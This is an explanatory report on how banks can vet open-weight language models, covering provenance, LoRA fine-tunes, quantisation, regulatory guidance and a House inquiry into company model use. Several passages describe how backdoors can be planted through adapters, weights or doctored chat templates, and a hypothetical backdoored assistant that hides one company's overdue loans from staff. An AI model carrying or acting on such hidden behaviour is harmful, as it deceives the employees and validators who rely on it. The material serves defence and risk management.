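# Model risk management for internal AI systems: where models come from, whether fine-tunes have been tampered with, and who may use them

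## What has to be decided before an organisation runs a model

Model risk management is an organisation's practice of listing the models it relies on, testing them independently, and controlling how people use and change them. Banks developed the practice for statistical models, such as those that estimate how many borrowers will default. It is harder to apply to language models. An organisation can now download a general-purpose model that somebody else trained, pay a third party to adapt it, and connect the result to its own confidential records. No programmer specified the model's behaviour line by line, and several people unknown to the organisation may have handled the file before it arrived.

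In a hypothetical case, a mid-sized bank wants an internal assistant for the staff who look after business customers. When an employee types a question, the assistant would search the customer's records, summarise what it finds and draft a letter. The bank does not want those records to leave its own machines, so it rules out commercial chatbots that run on their makers' servers and hires a contractor. The contractor downloads a freely available model, trains it further on 20,000 sample questions and answers, and delivers it as one file of about five gigabytes with a two-page description. The bank's head of model risk has to decide whether to give the model access to the records of 60,000 customers.

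Real banks are in similar positions. HSBC announced in December 2025 that it would host models from the French company Mistral on its own systems and build tools with Mistral's engineers. OCBC, a bank in Singapore, runs open-source language models on its own hardware, partly for security and partly to save money. According to the trade site CFOtech Asia, one contact-centre application would have cost OCBC $3 million in the public cloud, and the bank has 30 of them. Models that need less hardware are also becoming available. PYMNTS's *Small AI Models Give Banks a Way to Keep Sensitive Data In-House* (2026) describes a week of new models that run on a laptop or a single chip. Maor (2026) writes in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* that organisations usually adopt open-weight models for lower cost, privacy and control, and that many of them leave the accompanying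 risks unaddressed.

### From base model to working assistant

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what it does. The bank's model has eight billion of them, and nobody can tell by looking at them how it will answer a question about an overdue loan. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines an "open-weight" model as one whose weights anyone may download, so the bank can run the model with no connection to the company that trained it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer can patch or withdraw a model on its own servers, but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded or watch what happens to them, so if the developer later finds a serious fault, the bank's copy will still have it.

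The contractor found the base model (the model a fine-tune starts from) on a model hub, a public site for sharing models. On Hugging Face, the largest hub, people who upload a derived model can name its base model, and the site then displays the upload as an adapter, merge, quantised version or fine-tune of that base. *Model Cards*, Hugging Face's documentation for this feature, says that the uploader provides the base model's name and that the site infers the type of relation unless the uploader sets it. The ancestry shown on a hub therefore depends on what uploaders have declared.

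A fine-tune is a base model trained further on new data. The contractor used an inexpensive method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added weights, called the adapter. Most of a language model's weights sit in large rectangular tables. Suppose one such table, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA learns two thin tables, B (4,096 by 16) and A (16 by 4,096), and the adapted model uses W + BA wherever the base model used W. Together B and A hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W. A small adapter can still change behaviour a lot. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) notes that a malicious adapter can alter what a model does without changing any base weight.

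Next the contractor merged the adapter into the base model, which means computing W + BA once and saving the result as the new W. Tools can do this in a single step. For example, *tinker_cookbook.weights.build_hf_model*, a function from the AI lab Thinking Machines, takes a base model and an adapter and writes out a complete model, with options for compressing it and for the format in which it will run. Merging is convenient, but it makes the contractor's changes harder for the bank to inspect. If the bank has only the merged model, it must obtain the right base model and subtract it to recover the exact numbers the contractor added, which it could read directly from the adapter. The course page *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026) tells beginners to release the adapter by default and to record the exact base model and revision, and a buyer could reasonably demand the same.

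Quantisation, the next step, stores weights at lower numerical precision so that the model needs less memory. At 16 bits each, eight billion weights take 16 gigabytes. At four bits they take four gigabytes, and bookkeeping data brings the bank's file to about five. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) describes how this works for GGUF, a common format for models that run on local machines. The quantising program divides the weights into blocks. It stores a scale for each block and a small whole number for each weight, which is roughly the scale times that number. With a scale of 0.01, for example, weights of 0.068 and 0.072 are both stored as 7, which stands for 0.07. The program chooses scales that keep the rounding error small. It can also give some weights priority, using statistics from running the model over sample text chosen by whoever does the quantising.

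After the model is quantised, subtracting the base model no longer isolates the contractor's changes, because the difference also contains rounding error. The original developer's signature covers only the original weights, so it cannot verify the quantised copy. A signature on the quantised copy shows who published it but not whether it has been tampered with, because, as Liu and Tsai point out, a dishonest publisher can validly sign a tampered copy.

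Besides the weights, the file holds a tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model processes, and a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the layout that the model saw in training. The serving software, which loads the model and answers requests, runs the template every time, before the model processes the employee's question. Somebody who edits the template can therefore change the answers without changing the weights, as Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. They add that developers usually release full-precision weights and leave volunteers to make the compressed files that people run, so the template is often handled by someone the organisation does not know.

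Finally, the bank connects the assistant to tools, in this case a search over customer files and a function that drafts e-mails. The search lets people who would not normally be considered suppliers influence the assistant. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists "resource control" among an attacker's possible capabilities, meaning the power to alter documents that a model reads while it runs. Every customer of the bank has some of that power, because customers' letters go into the files the assistant reads.

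| Step | Who could change something | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The developer; people who write web pages that end up in its training data; anyone who takes over the hub account | Weights, tokenizer, template, loading code |
| Fine-tune or adapter | The contractor's staff; whoever prepares the sample questions, including the bank | Training examples, added weights |
| Merge | The contractor; the makers of the merging tool | Which base and which adapter go in |
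| Quantised copy | Whoever runs the quantising program, often a third party | Weights, recipe, sample text, template |
| Serving software | Its programmers and those of the packages it depends on; the bank's administrators | Code, settings, standing instructions to the model |
| Tools and documents | Toolmakers; staff and customers who write to the files | What the model reads and what it can do |

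Casper and colleagues argue that more stages in a chain like this one give a single bad actor more places to add harmful behaviour and make it harder to establish afterwards who was responsible.

### Malicious code and malicious weights

A bad file from the contractor may contain a program that copies passwords from the server when the serving software loads the file. Or it may load normally and contain only the expected tables of numbers, but cause the assistant to leave a certain shell company's overdue loans out of its summary whenever a customer file mentions that company.

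Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes these cases. Malicious code in a model file is ordinary malware, and the first defence against it is malware scanning and standard software security. The omitted loans are a backdoor, which is behaviour that somebody planted in the model and that appears only when a particular condition, called the trigger, is met. Here the trigger is the company's name. A malware scanner can't detect the backdoor because the weights contain no instructions for the computer to run, only numbers that make some answers more likely than others. NIST likewise says that scanning helps against some supply-chain risks but that detecting poisoned models requires new methods.

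Testing a model's behaviour means loading and running it, which sets off any malware in the file. The bank should therefore scan the file before loading it, and load it on an isolated machine.

A scanner may miss a doctored chat template, because templates normally contain code and the added code may only insert a sentence into the model's instructions when a certain phrase appears. Comparing the weights with the originals would not reveal the change either. Somebody has to read the template or compare it with the one the original developer published.

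*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists long passages of text, topics and changes of language among the triggers that researchers have used, so a trigger need not be an odd string of characters. It also describes unwanted changes that have no trigger. After further training, a model may refuse harmful requests less often, or harmless ones more often, across all sorts of conversations, even if nobody intended it. The bank therefore has to allow for both carelessness and deliberate tampering by a contractor.

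### Three questions about one file

The bank needs to know whether the delivered model comes from the base model the contractor names, because the licence, known faults and published safety tests all apply to a particular model. A model's provenance is the chain of training and conversion steps that leads from earlier weights to the delivered ones. Records can document this chain, and lineage tests can check the model itself for traces of an earlier one.

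Update review has to determine whether the fine-tune does only what the bank asked for. A truthful account of the model's origins doesn't settle this, since the contractor could have started from the model it named and still taught it to hide the loans. Ordinary testing can only partly settle it. If reviewers put 3,000 realistic questions to the assistant and see no bad answer, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one such question in a thousand gets a bad answer, because a clean run of that length would be improbable at any higher rate (for n clean trials the bound is about 3/n). But the bound covers only questions drawn in the same way as the test questions. If no test file mentions the shell company, the 3,000 good answers give no information about how the assistant handles a file that does.

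The organisation must decide who or what may reach the model and its data, even if the model is known to be harmless. An employee might use the assistant to read a file that the bank's rules bar them from reading. A customer's letter might contain an instruction addressed to the assistant. An administrator might copy the weights, which can retain passages of the customer correspondence used in training. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang stress that each of these routes needs its own protection, because preventing a model from memorising its training data does not stop a search tool from returning more than it should.

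Strict access controls can partly compensate for weak evidence that a fine-tune has not been tampered with. NIST suggests treating models as untrusted components and designing the surrounding system so that a malicious output does less damage. If the assistant cannot send anything outside the bank, a hidden instruction to send customer data out will fail. This limit does not help with the missing loans, because that wrong answer goes to an employee who is entitled to ask.

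### Inventory, validation and control of changes

Model risk management makes answering these questions routine. US bank supervisors revised their guidance on it in April 2026, but the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* excludes generative AI.

An inventory is the list of models in use, with enough detail about each to act on. For the assistant, an entry that reads "customer chatbot, version 1" is nearly useless. If researchers announce a flaw in some base model, the bank needs to find every system that descends from it within hours. So the entry should give the base model and its revision, the adapter, the template, the serving software, the connected tools, a named owner, and a hash of the delivered file. (A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes; in practice any alteration produces a different one.)

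Independent validation means that people who did not build the model, and who gain nothing from its approval, test whether it does its job and where it fails. The contractor's own results are worth reading, but the contractor chose the tests. Validators can, for example, put the same questions to the fine-tune and its base model and study where the answers differ. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend this comparison for safety and privacy as well as usefulness.

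Change control is needed because an approval applies only to a particular combination of model, software and permissions. Someone may later swap in a smaller quantised copy of the model to save memory, update the serving software, or let the assistant send e-mails that it previously only drafted. Each of these changes is sensible, but it leaves the organisation running a system that nobody has validated. The organisation therefore has to decide in advance which changes require a new test and who may approve them.

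### What each kind of evidence can show

The sources of evidence on all this have different limits. Supervisory texts show what authorities expect of an organisation, but not whether organisations comply or whether compliance helps. Surveys get closer to practice, but they record what respondents believe about their own organisation, so they miss models the respondents don't know about. Investigators who examine the systems directly can find such models, though usually in only a few places at a time.

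Researchers can count the files in public repositories, including those that a scanner flags. Some flagged files may be false alarms, and the count of flagged files omits anything the scanner misses. Researchers cannot tell from these counts how many organisations ran the files.

Cryptographic records provide the firmest evidence, though only on narrow questions. A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key signed these exact bytes, but it does not show how a model behaves.

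The practical value of a statistical test often depends most on its false positive rate, the share of clean models it wrongly flags. Suppose the bank screens 1,000 models, one of which has a backdoor, with a test that catches 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. It should expect about ten false alarms, and a flagged model has roughly a one in twelve chance of having a backdoor. The test may still be useful if somebody has time to examine ten or eleven models closely.

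Theory can prove things that no number of trials could, such as that every test of a certain type must miss some backdoor, but a proof is only as relevant as its assumptions are realistic. In controlled experiments, researchers plant the backdoor themselves, so they know the right answer and can measure how often a method finds it, but only for the kinds of backdoor they thought of. Results from different experiments may not be comparable because, as Li and colleagues explain, some assume an attacker who can only slip examples into the training data, while others assume one who edits the weights directly, publishes a poisoned adapter, or works through a commercial fine-tuning service.

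Unlike experiments, incident reports can show that a problem has happened to someone in practice. They are a poor guide to how often it happens, because a backdoor that works as its maker intended produces no report.

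## What bank supervisors and security standards ask for

For 15 years, guidance known as SR 11-7 (its Federal Reserve letter number) set the standard for how American banks check their models. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017. All three agencies withdrew it in April 2026. The replacement keeps its main ideas but in less detail, so the 2011 text is still the better guide to what supervisors mean by a well-managed model.

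### The 2011 guidance

The agencies built the 2011 guidance around "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limits and get it changed. They thought it required the right incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on launching models on time has the wrong incentives, and one whose objections the head of lending can ignore lacks influence. Developers could do some of the testing themselves if someone independent reviewed it critically and did further tests.

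Validators were to start by assessing a model's conceptual soundness, meaning the quality of its design and the evidence behind it. For a model that predicts loan defaults, they would ask why the developer chose its variables and whether the borrowers in the training data resemble the bank's own. They would also change the inputs slightly and check whether the predictions changed by a sensible amount.

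Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what later happened. Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of defaulting within a year. About 200 should default, and if defaults are independent, the number should fall between about 173 and 227 95% of the time. If 320 borrowers default, either the model is wrong or something like a recession has hit many borrowers at once, and the bank has to find out which. The agencies also wanted banks to monitor models continuously, review each one at least once a year, and track how often staff override its output, since frequent overrides suggest the model needs work.

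These methods are hard to apply to the assistant in the bank's case. No later event shows whether a summary of a customer's file was right, so a reviewer has to read the file and decide what the summary should have contained. Counting overrides doesn't help much, because employees correct only the errors they notice. An employee who doesn't know that the summary left out the overdue loans won't correct it.

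The 2011 rules on record-keeping transfer better to AI systems. The agencies wanted controls so that only approved people could change a model's code, and every change was logged and could be audited. They also wanted banks to list a variation of a model as a separate model if it needed its own validation, and to cross-reference it with the other variations. Under that rule, a four-bit copy of the assistant would probably get its own inventory entry, if validators accepted that quantisation can change how it behaves.

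Banks were to apply the same principles to models they bought. The agencies told them to obtain evidence of how the vendor had developed the product, the vendor's test results, and a statement of where the product might fail. If the vendor kept its code secret, the bank was to rely more on testing how the model responded to different inputs and comparing it with other models. The bank was also to document and justify any customisation, and to plan for the vendor going out of business. The contractor's two-page description would fall well short of this.

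The guidance has a larger gap for the bank's purposes. The agencies gave two main reasons for model risk: a model may contain fundamental errors, or people may misuse a sound one. Neither covers a contractor who deliberately adds a fault. Evidence from the vendor is a reasonable defence against honest mistakes, because an honest vendor will usually disclose what it knows, but a dishonest vendor can supply complete documents and good test results for a model that still leaves out the shell company's loans.

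### The revision of April 2026

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued the replacement on 17 April 2026, as letter SR 26-2 and Bulletin 2026-13 respectively. The OCC (2026) presented it in a news release as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden on banks. The bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the OCC's examination handbook on the subject and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

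The new text defines a model as any complex quantitative method that uses theories from statistics, economics or finance to turn data into numerical estimates. The agencies exclude simple spreadsheet arithmetic, and rule-based software that uses no such theory. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell thinks the narrower wording is probably meant to reduce the number of systems the guidance covers.

The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A smaller bank may still need it if its models are widespread and complex, or if its business goes beyond traditional community banking. For the banks it supervises, the FDIC had set a similar threshold of $1 billion in its version of the 2011 guidance.

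The new guidance is also explicitly unenforceable, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. Davis Polk, another law firm, calls this a deliberate departure, because examiners had long treated the 2011 text as if it had the force of law. But the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. In a footnote to the guidance, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies reserve the right to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices resulting from poor model risk management. An examiner therefore can't fault a bank merely for skipping a step in the guidance, but can do so if the omission left the bank in danger.

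The new guidance keeps effective challenge, conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and monitoring, but drops much of the detail. Review timing now depends on the model instead of being annual, and an inventory needs only "sufficient information to understand model risks". The agencies also removed the passage about allowing only approved people to change models and logging the changes, which was among the most useful sentences in the old guidance for a bank worried that somebody might swap one model file for another.

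The section on vendors is shorter too. A bank should still validate what it buys, or have an outside party do so, and learn about the product's design, development data and performance. It should also keep monitoring the product and justify any customisation. The agencies acknowledge that vendors may withhold code, data or methods. They no longer tell banks to require development evidence and test results from a vendor, or to plan for losing that vendor.

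The agencies say they based both versions on supervisory experience and the industry's views or experience. Neither version gives figures on whether banks that followed such advice had fewer failures, so a bank that relaxes its annual reviews can't tell from either text how much protection it loses.

### Generative AI outside the guidance

The 2026 guidance doesn't apply directly to the bank's assistant. In a footnote to the definition, the agencies exclude generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions towards a goal. The only reason they give is that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They add that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls on any system the guidance doesn't cover. The OCC's bulletin repeats the exclusion but omits this qualification, so a banker who read only the bulletin could wrongly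 conclude that these systems need no controls.

American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that the agencies removed the old framework without replacing it, though it concedes that the 2011 guidance suited language models badly and that rigid use of it was slowing careful deployment. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors generative AI and who challenges the results, and the bank will have to guess which answers are good enough. A second American Banker opinion article, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, defends the exclusion of generative AI, arguing that the technology is changing too fast for any fixed framework, but adds that existing expectations about risk still apply. Both articles would still have banks manage the risks of generative AI.

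Formally, the exclusion removed less than critics suggest, because the 2011 definition covered only methods with quantitative output, and the assistant writes prose. Bankers don't use it for the probabilities it calculates for each possible next word, though one could argue that these are quantitative estimates. For qualitative approaches outside the definition, the agencies had asked in 2011 only for "a rigorous control process". Banks were already unsure how the guidance on model risk and on third parties applied to AI, and in October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association asked the federal government to clarify this (CBA, 2025). Six months later the agencies excluded generative AI from the model risk guidance but did not say what banks should do about it.

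The agencies' reason for the exclusion is only partly convincing. Outcomes analysis suits language models poorly, and a bank forced to perform it might produce impressive tables that prove little. But the advice that validators should be independent, competent and influential still applies to new kinds of model. It would be better for the agencies to handle rapid change by revising their guidance often than by issuing none.

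In April the agencies promised a public request for information on model risk management "in the near future", with particular attention to banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The announcement doesn't list the questions, and it is unclear whether the agencies have issued the request. In an earlier request, in March 2021, they asked banks how they used AI, how they governed and controlled it, and what difficulties they met, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Seek Information on Banks' Use of AI, Machine Learning* (2021). That was more than a year before chatbots built on language models came into wide use.

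### What examiners may ask

Examiners have begun asking about AI without waiting for a new standard. They were doing so during routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use. Harker's *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) argues that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely.

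On 4 November the OCC followed with a framework for its own examiners, announced in its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for all AI, so the title does not imply abilities beyond human ones. The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance excludes (OCC, 2026). The agency expects to update it regularly, which is sensible given how quickly AI is changing. It also discloses that it used AI to help prepare the text, which a human reviewed and approved.

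The OCC suggests that controls should grow stricter as the possible consequences of failure increase, however simple or sophisticated the technology. Its example is a simple rule-based agent that can start payments, which could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The bank's assistant also only drafts, but that doesn't make it low-risk, because it reads the records of 60,000 customers. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists data sensitivity, provenance, the scope of permissions, autonomy and whether actions can be reversed among the factors that may affect a system's rating.

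As Morrison Foerster describes it, the framework makes several suggestions relevant to the bank's concerns. A bank may document who or what can invoke a system, which data it can reach and what actions it can take, and do so again after any material change. It may link these limits to provenance in its inventory. Security controls may cover the integrity of the model as well as the data, and may treat an agent's tools and permissions as part of what an attacker could exploit. Monitoring may look for rare events that could do serious harm as well as at average performance. Looking for rare events is particularly useful for detecting a backdoor, since a model that misbehaves only when a prompt contains one company's name will still perform very well on average.

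Each of these is something a bank "may" do. The OCC says the framework creates no expectations for banks, and banks do not have to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The US banking text that best fits the assistant therefore places no obligations on the bank. A prudent bank would still prepare answers, because its examiner may use the framework.

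Recent policies have also made it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism of banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to scrap these policies, warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-related risks.

### Britain and Canada

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) defines models more broadly. Its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), usually called SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 and covers methods with qualitative as well as numerical output, so an assistant that writes summaries can count as a model. The PRA expects a bank to satisfy itself that a vendor's model has been validated as strictly as the bank's own models, and to validate its own use of the product. It also expects an approval process for changes and periodic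 revalidation. These are supervisory expectations rather than legal rules, and they apply only to firms with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models, which many mid-sized lenders don't have.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025. OSFI includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model and applies the guideline to all federally regulated banks and insurers, with effort in proportion to risk. It expects controls from a model's design to its retirement, including for models bought from others. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027, so a Canadian bank with the same assistant would have about five months to prepare.

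Both texts apply to the assistant more directly than the US guidance does, but they too deal mainly with models that are wrong by accident. They would give a British or Canadian validator firm grounds for demanding documents from the contractor but little help in deciding whether to believe them.

### Security guidance from NIST

NIST writes for organisations that expect attackers, and two of its voluntary documents cover AI. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is the more general one. It encourages organisations to keep an inventory of AI systems, manage the risks of third-party components, and monitor any pre-trained models they build on. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) adds recommendations for AI to NIST's existing advice on secure software, and is meant for both buyers and makers of AI systems.

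The 2024 NIST document recommends verifying the provenance and integrity of a model before using it, and doing the same for related parts, including fine-tuning data, configuration settings and adaptation layers such as LoRA adapters. It also recommends that producers keep provenance records for each release, for example in a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a system's components. This gives the bank a reason to ask the contractor for the adapter and training examples as well as the finished file.

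To control changes, NIST recommends hashes or digital signatures, which let a recipient check whether a file has changed since its release. It also recommends keeping a protected archive of each version, giving people and programs only the access they need, and guarding model weights against copying and alteration. Stronger measures include requiring more than one person to authorise access and keeping weights on machines with no network connection. NIST leaves the organisation to choose among these measures according to risk, whereas the research institute RAND has defined graded levels of security for weights.

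NIST also tells organisations to scan and test acquired models for vulnerabilities and malicious content. This is the closest any of these documents comes to recommending a check for backdoors in fine-tunes. But its value depends on the tests available, and NIST doesn't say which test would show whether a fine-tune contains a backdoor.

### Deadlines for developers

The White House has meanwhile obtained voluntary commitments from companies that develop models. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the commitments, which were signed with President Trump in September.

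The bank could eventually learn something about its base model from such an audit, if one of the six companies made the model and the auditor's findings became public. It would learn nothing about what the contractor did to the model afterwards. The commitments also don't cover Mistral, whose models HSBC has chosen to host.

### The contractor's file under these texts

| Text | Standing in December 2026 | Origin | Changes | Access |
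|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 | Withdrawn | Evidence of development from the vendor | Only approved people alter code; log every change | Limits on how staff use a model |
| SR 26-2 | Current but unenforceable; excludes the assistant | Understanding of the vendor's design and data | Justification of customisation | No specific advice |
| OCC framework | Aid for examiners; sets no expectations for banks | Provenance in the inventory and risk rating | Fresh assessment after a material change | Who may invoke the system, what it may read and do |
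| SS1/23 | In force for firms with approved internal capital models | Vendor validation to the bank's own standard | Approval and periodic revalidation | Little specific advice |
| E-23 | Takes effect on 1 May 2027 | Covers third-party models | Controls throughout the model's life | Little specific advice |
| NIST (2024) | Voluntary | Verification of models and adapters before use | Hashes, signatures and archived releases | Least necessary access to weights and data |

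The bank gets the most usable help on access. Following the OCC's suggestions, the bank could write down that only staff who look after business customers may use the assistant, that the assistant may open only records the employee could already open, and that it may draft letters but not send them. The OCC also includes prompts, outputs and logs among the data a bank may need to govern, which matters here because an employee's question may contain as much confidential detail as the customer's file. The bank's remaining decisions are mostly about numerical limits, such as how many files one employee may retrieve in an hour before someone investigates.

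To follow the advice on origin, the contractor could name a base model, describe the training data and supply test results. That might satisfy most of these supervisors even if nobody checks whether the delivered weights derive from the named model. NIST does recommend verification, but the contractor has merged and quantised the model, so its hash will not match any that the original developer published. The hash would also fail to match if the contractor had started from a different model, so the mismatch does not show whether the contractor was honest about the base model.

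The most open question is still whether the fine-tune does anything nobody asked for. Neither version of the US guidance sets a minimum number of test questions, an acceptable false positive rate or a tolerable chance of missing a backdoor. One bank could put 100 questions to the assistant and another 100,000, and both could report that they had validated it in proportion to the risk, even if none of the questions mentioned the shell company.

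The 2011 guidance advised a bank that couldn't complete its validation to record the fact, tell users and senior management, and make up for the uncertainty with other controls. In this case, the bank might limit the assistant's permissions and have someone compare a random sample of its summaries with the underlying files every week. The bank could also list overdue loans with an ordinary database query, so that no employee relies on the model's summaries to find them.

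## What organisations know about the models they run

An inventory can list only the models that somebody in the organisation knows about. The most detailed recent evidence on what companies know is *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 50-page report that two committees of the US House of Representatives published on 20 November 2026. The committees were worried about Chinese open-weight models, but much of what they learned applies to any company that runs a model somebody else trained.

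### The House investigation

Over seven months, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees read the companies' written responses and internal evaluation records, and drew on classified briefings and closed meetings with federal agencies, industry and academics. Jones (2026) reports in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* that the first letters asked about the companies' use of Chinese models, their reasons for choosing them and their contact with the developers.

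Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, which is similar to the job the bank plans for its own assistant. At that volume, a fault that ruined one summary in 10,000 would ruin about 25 a day.

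Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI but sold it under its own name. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the base model. Until then, even a Cursor customer that kept a careful inventory of its models could have listed Composer 2 as American, with no reason to doubt it.

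DoorDash engineers had tried, or at least downloaded, models from six or more Chinese companies. DoorDash told the committees that it had made "non-trivial" use of 25 Chinese model families, meaning that it spent at least $5,000 on computing and serving costs for each (Bot Mutiny, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*, 2026). One model was so deeply embedded in a larger system that replacing it could take six months, but DoorDash said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

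The $5,000 threshold would be a poor rule for an inventory, though it may have suited the investigators' question. If a graphics processor rents for $2 an hour, a model could run on it continuously for more than three months before it cost $5,000. The bank's assistant could read all 60,000 customer files in that time. A "family" can also contain many versions, so DoorDash couldn't tell from a list of 25 families which exact files were running.

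### Why downloaded models are hard to track

Nobody has to sign a contract to download open weights. Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had paid Chinese developers nothing and had no commercial agreement with them. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models on a large scale, yet an auditor who searched either company's accounts for payments to Alibaba would therefore find none. The committees' chairmen add that a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from, so other companies that use the product may also be unable to trace the model's origin.

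Public counts are only a partial substitute. The committees say that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the preceding year on the leading site for open models. But downloads may not reflect use, since Airbnb could download a model once and use it for millions of conversations, while a badly configured server might download the same file every time it restarts. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall cites a Mozilla report on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach many models. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese and open-weight. This measures use better than downloads do, but it leaves out models that companies run on their own machines.

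The committees made 12 recommendations, with one group under the heading "Know What Is Running". Their proposals for tracing models include a provenance standard and an AI bill of materials. They also want systematic evaluation of Chinese models, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Cursor's customers could have learned about Moonshot's model from a bill of materials if Anysphere had filled it in truthfully.

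The investigation cannot show how common any of this is. The committees call the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive" and did not choose them at random. When they opened the inquiry, they pointed to an October 2025 remark by Airbnb's chief executive that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen (Washington Examiner, *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*, 2026). Their letter to DoorDash cited a public post by one of its founders. Companies that talk openly about their models probably know more about them than most, so the typical company may have worse records than these three.

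The chairmen, both Republicans, also had a political aim. House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the press release that accompanied the findings, is subtitled "China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models". Chinese industry experts in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) call the inquiry politically driven, though Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and has its own interest in the matter. The facts about the three companies are still fairly reliable, since the companies supplied most of them and had little reason to exaggerate. The claims about Beijing's intentions depend on other evidence, some of it in a classified annex.

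### Surveys of workplace practice

Surveys cover many more organisations, but in much less detail. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers. More than half said their AI could act on its own, and 87% pointed to a gap in how their organisation approves and controls AI. A random sample of that size would have a sampling error of only about one percentage point. The vagueness of the complaint is a bigger problem, because the 87% could include both a manager who wants slightly quicker approvals and one who has no idea which agents are running.

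Executives also report that written rules have limited effect. Stacker's *79% of company execs say employees work around their AI governance policies* (2026) reports that 91% of executives say their organisation has AI policies. If the 79% and 91% refer to the same group, at least 70% of executives say both that their organisation has AI policies and that employees work around them.

Employees may not have heard of the policy. SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Nearly Half of Canadian Workers Have No Employer Guidance* (2026) reports that nearly half of the office workers surveyed had received no guidance from their employer on using AI safely. This is consistent with the executives' 91%, because a company can write a policy and never explain it to its staff, but it suggests that surveying only managers would give too favourable a picture.

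*Shadow AI becomes a massive enterprise liability* (Hale, 2026) reports that two-thirds of workers use AI tools their employer has not approved, and that workers share sensitive business and customer information with public AI services. This puts the same records at risk as a doctored fine-tune would. If the bank's assistant is slow or refuses too many requests, an employee may paste a customer's file into a public chatbot instead, and the bank's limits on its own assistant would not prevent that.

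In SecurityInfoWatch's *Kiteworks Survey Finds Widespread AI Governance and Data Security Gaps* (2026), 80% of organisations report at least one security or AI-related incident in the past year. This is the most alarming figure, but it is one of the least informative because it could include organisations whose only incident was an ordinary phishing e-mail. Kiteworks sells data-security products, so it benefits if readers find the number frightening.

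None of these percentages measures whether an organisation has a complete list of its models or limits which records each model can access. It would be more useful to ask respondents to name the base model and revision behind one of their fine-tunes, and to record how long they take to find out. Their answers would be harder to inflate than opinions about governance, and organisations need this information when researchers announce a flaw.

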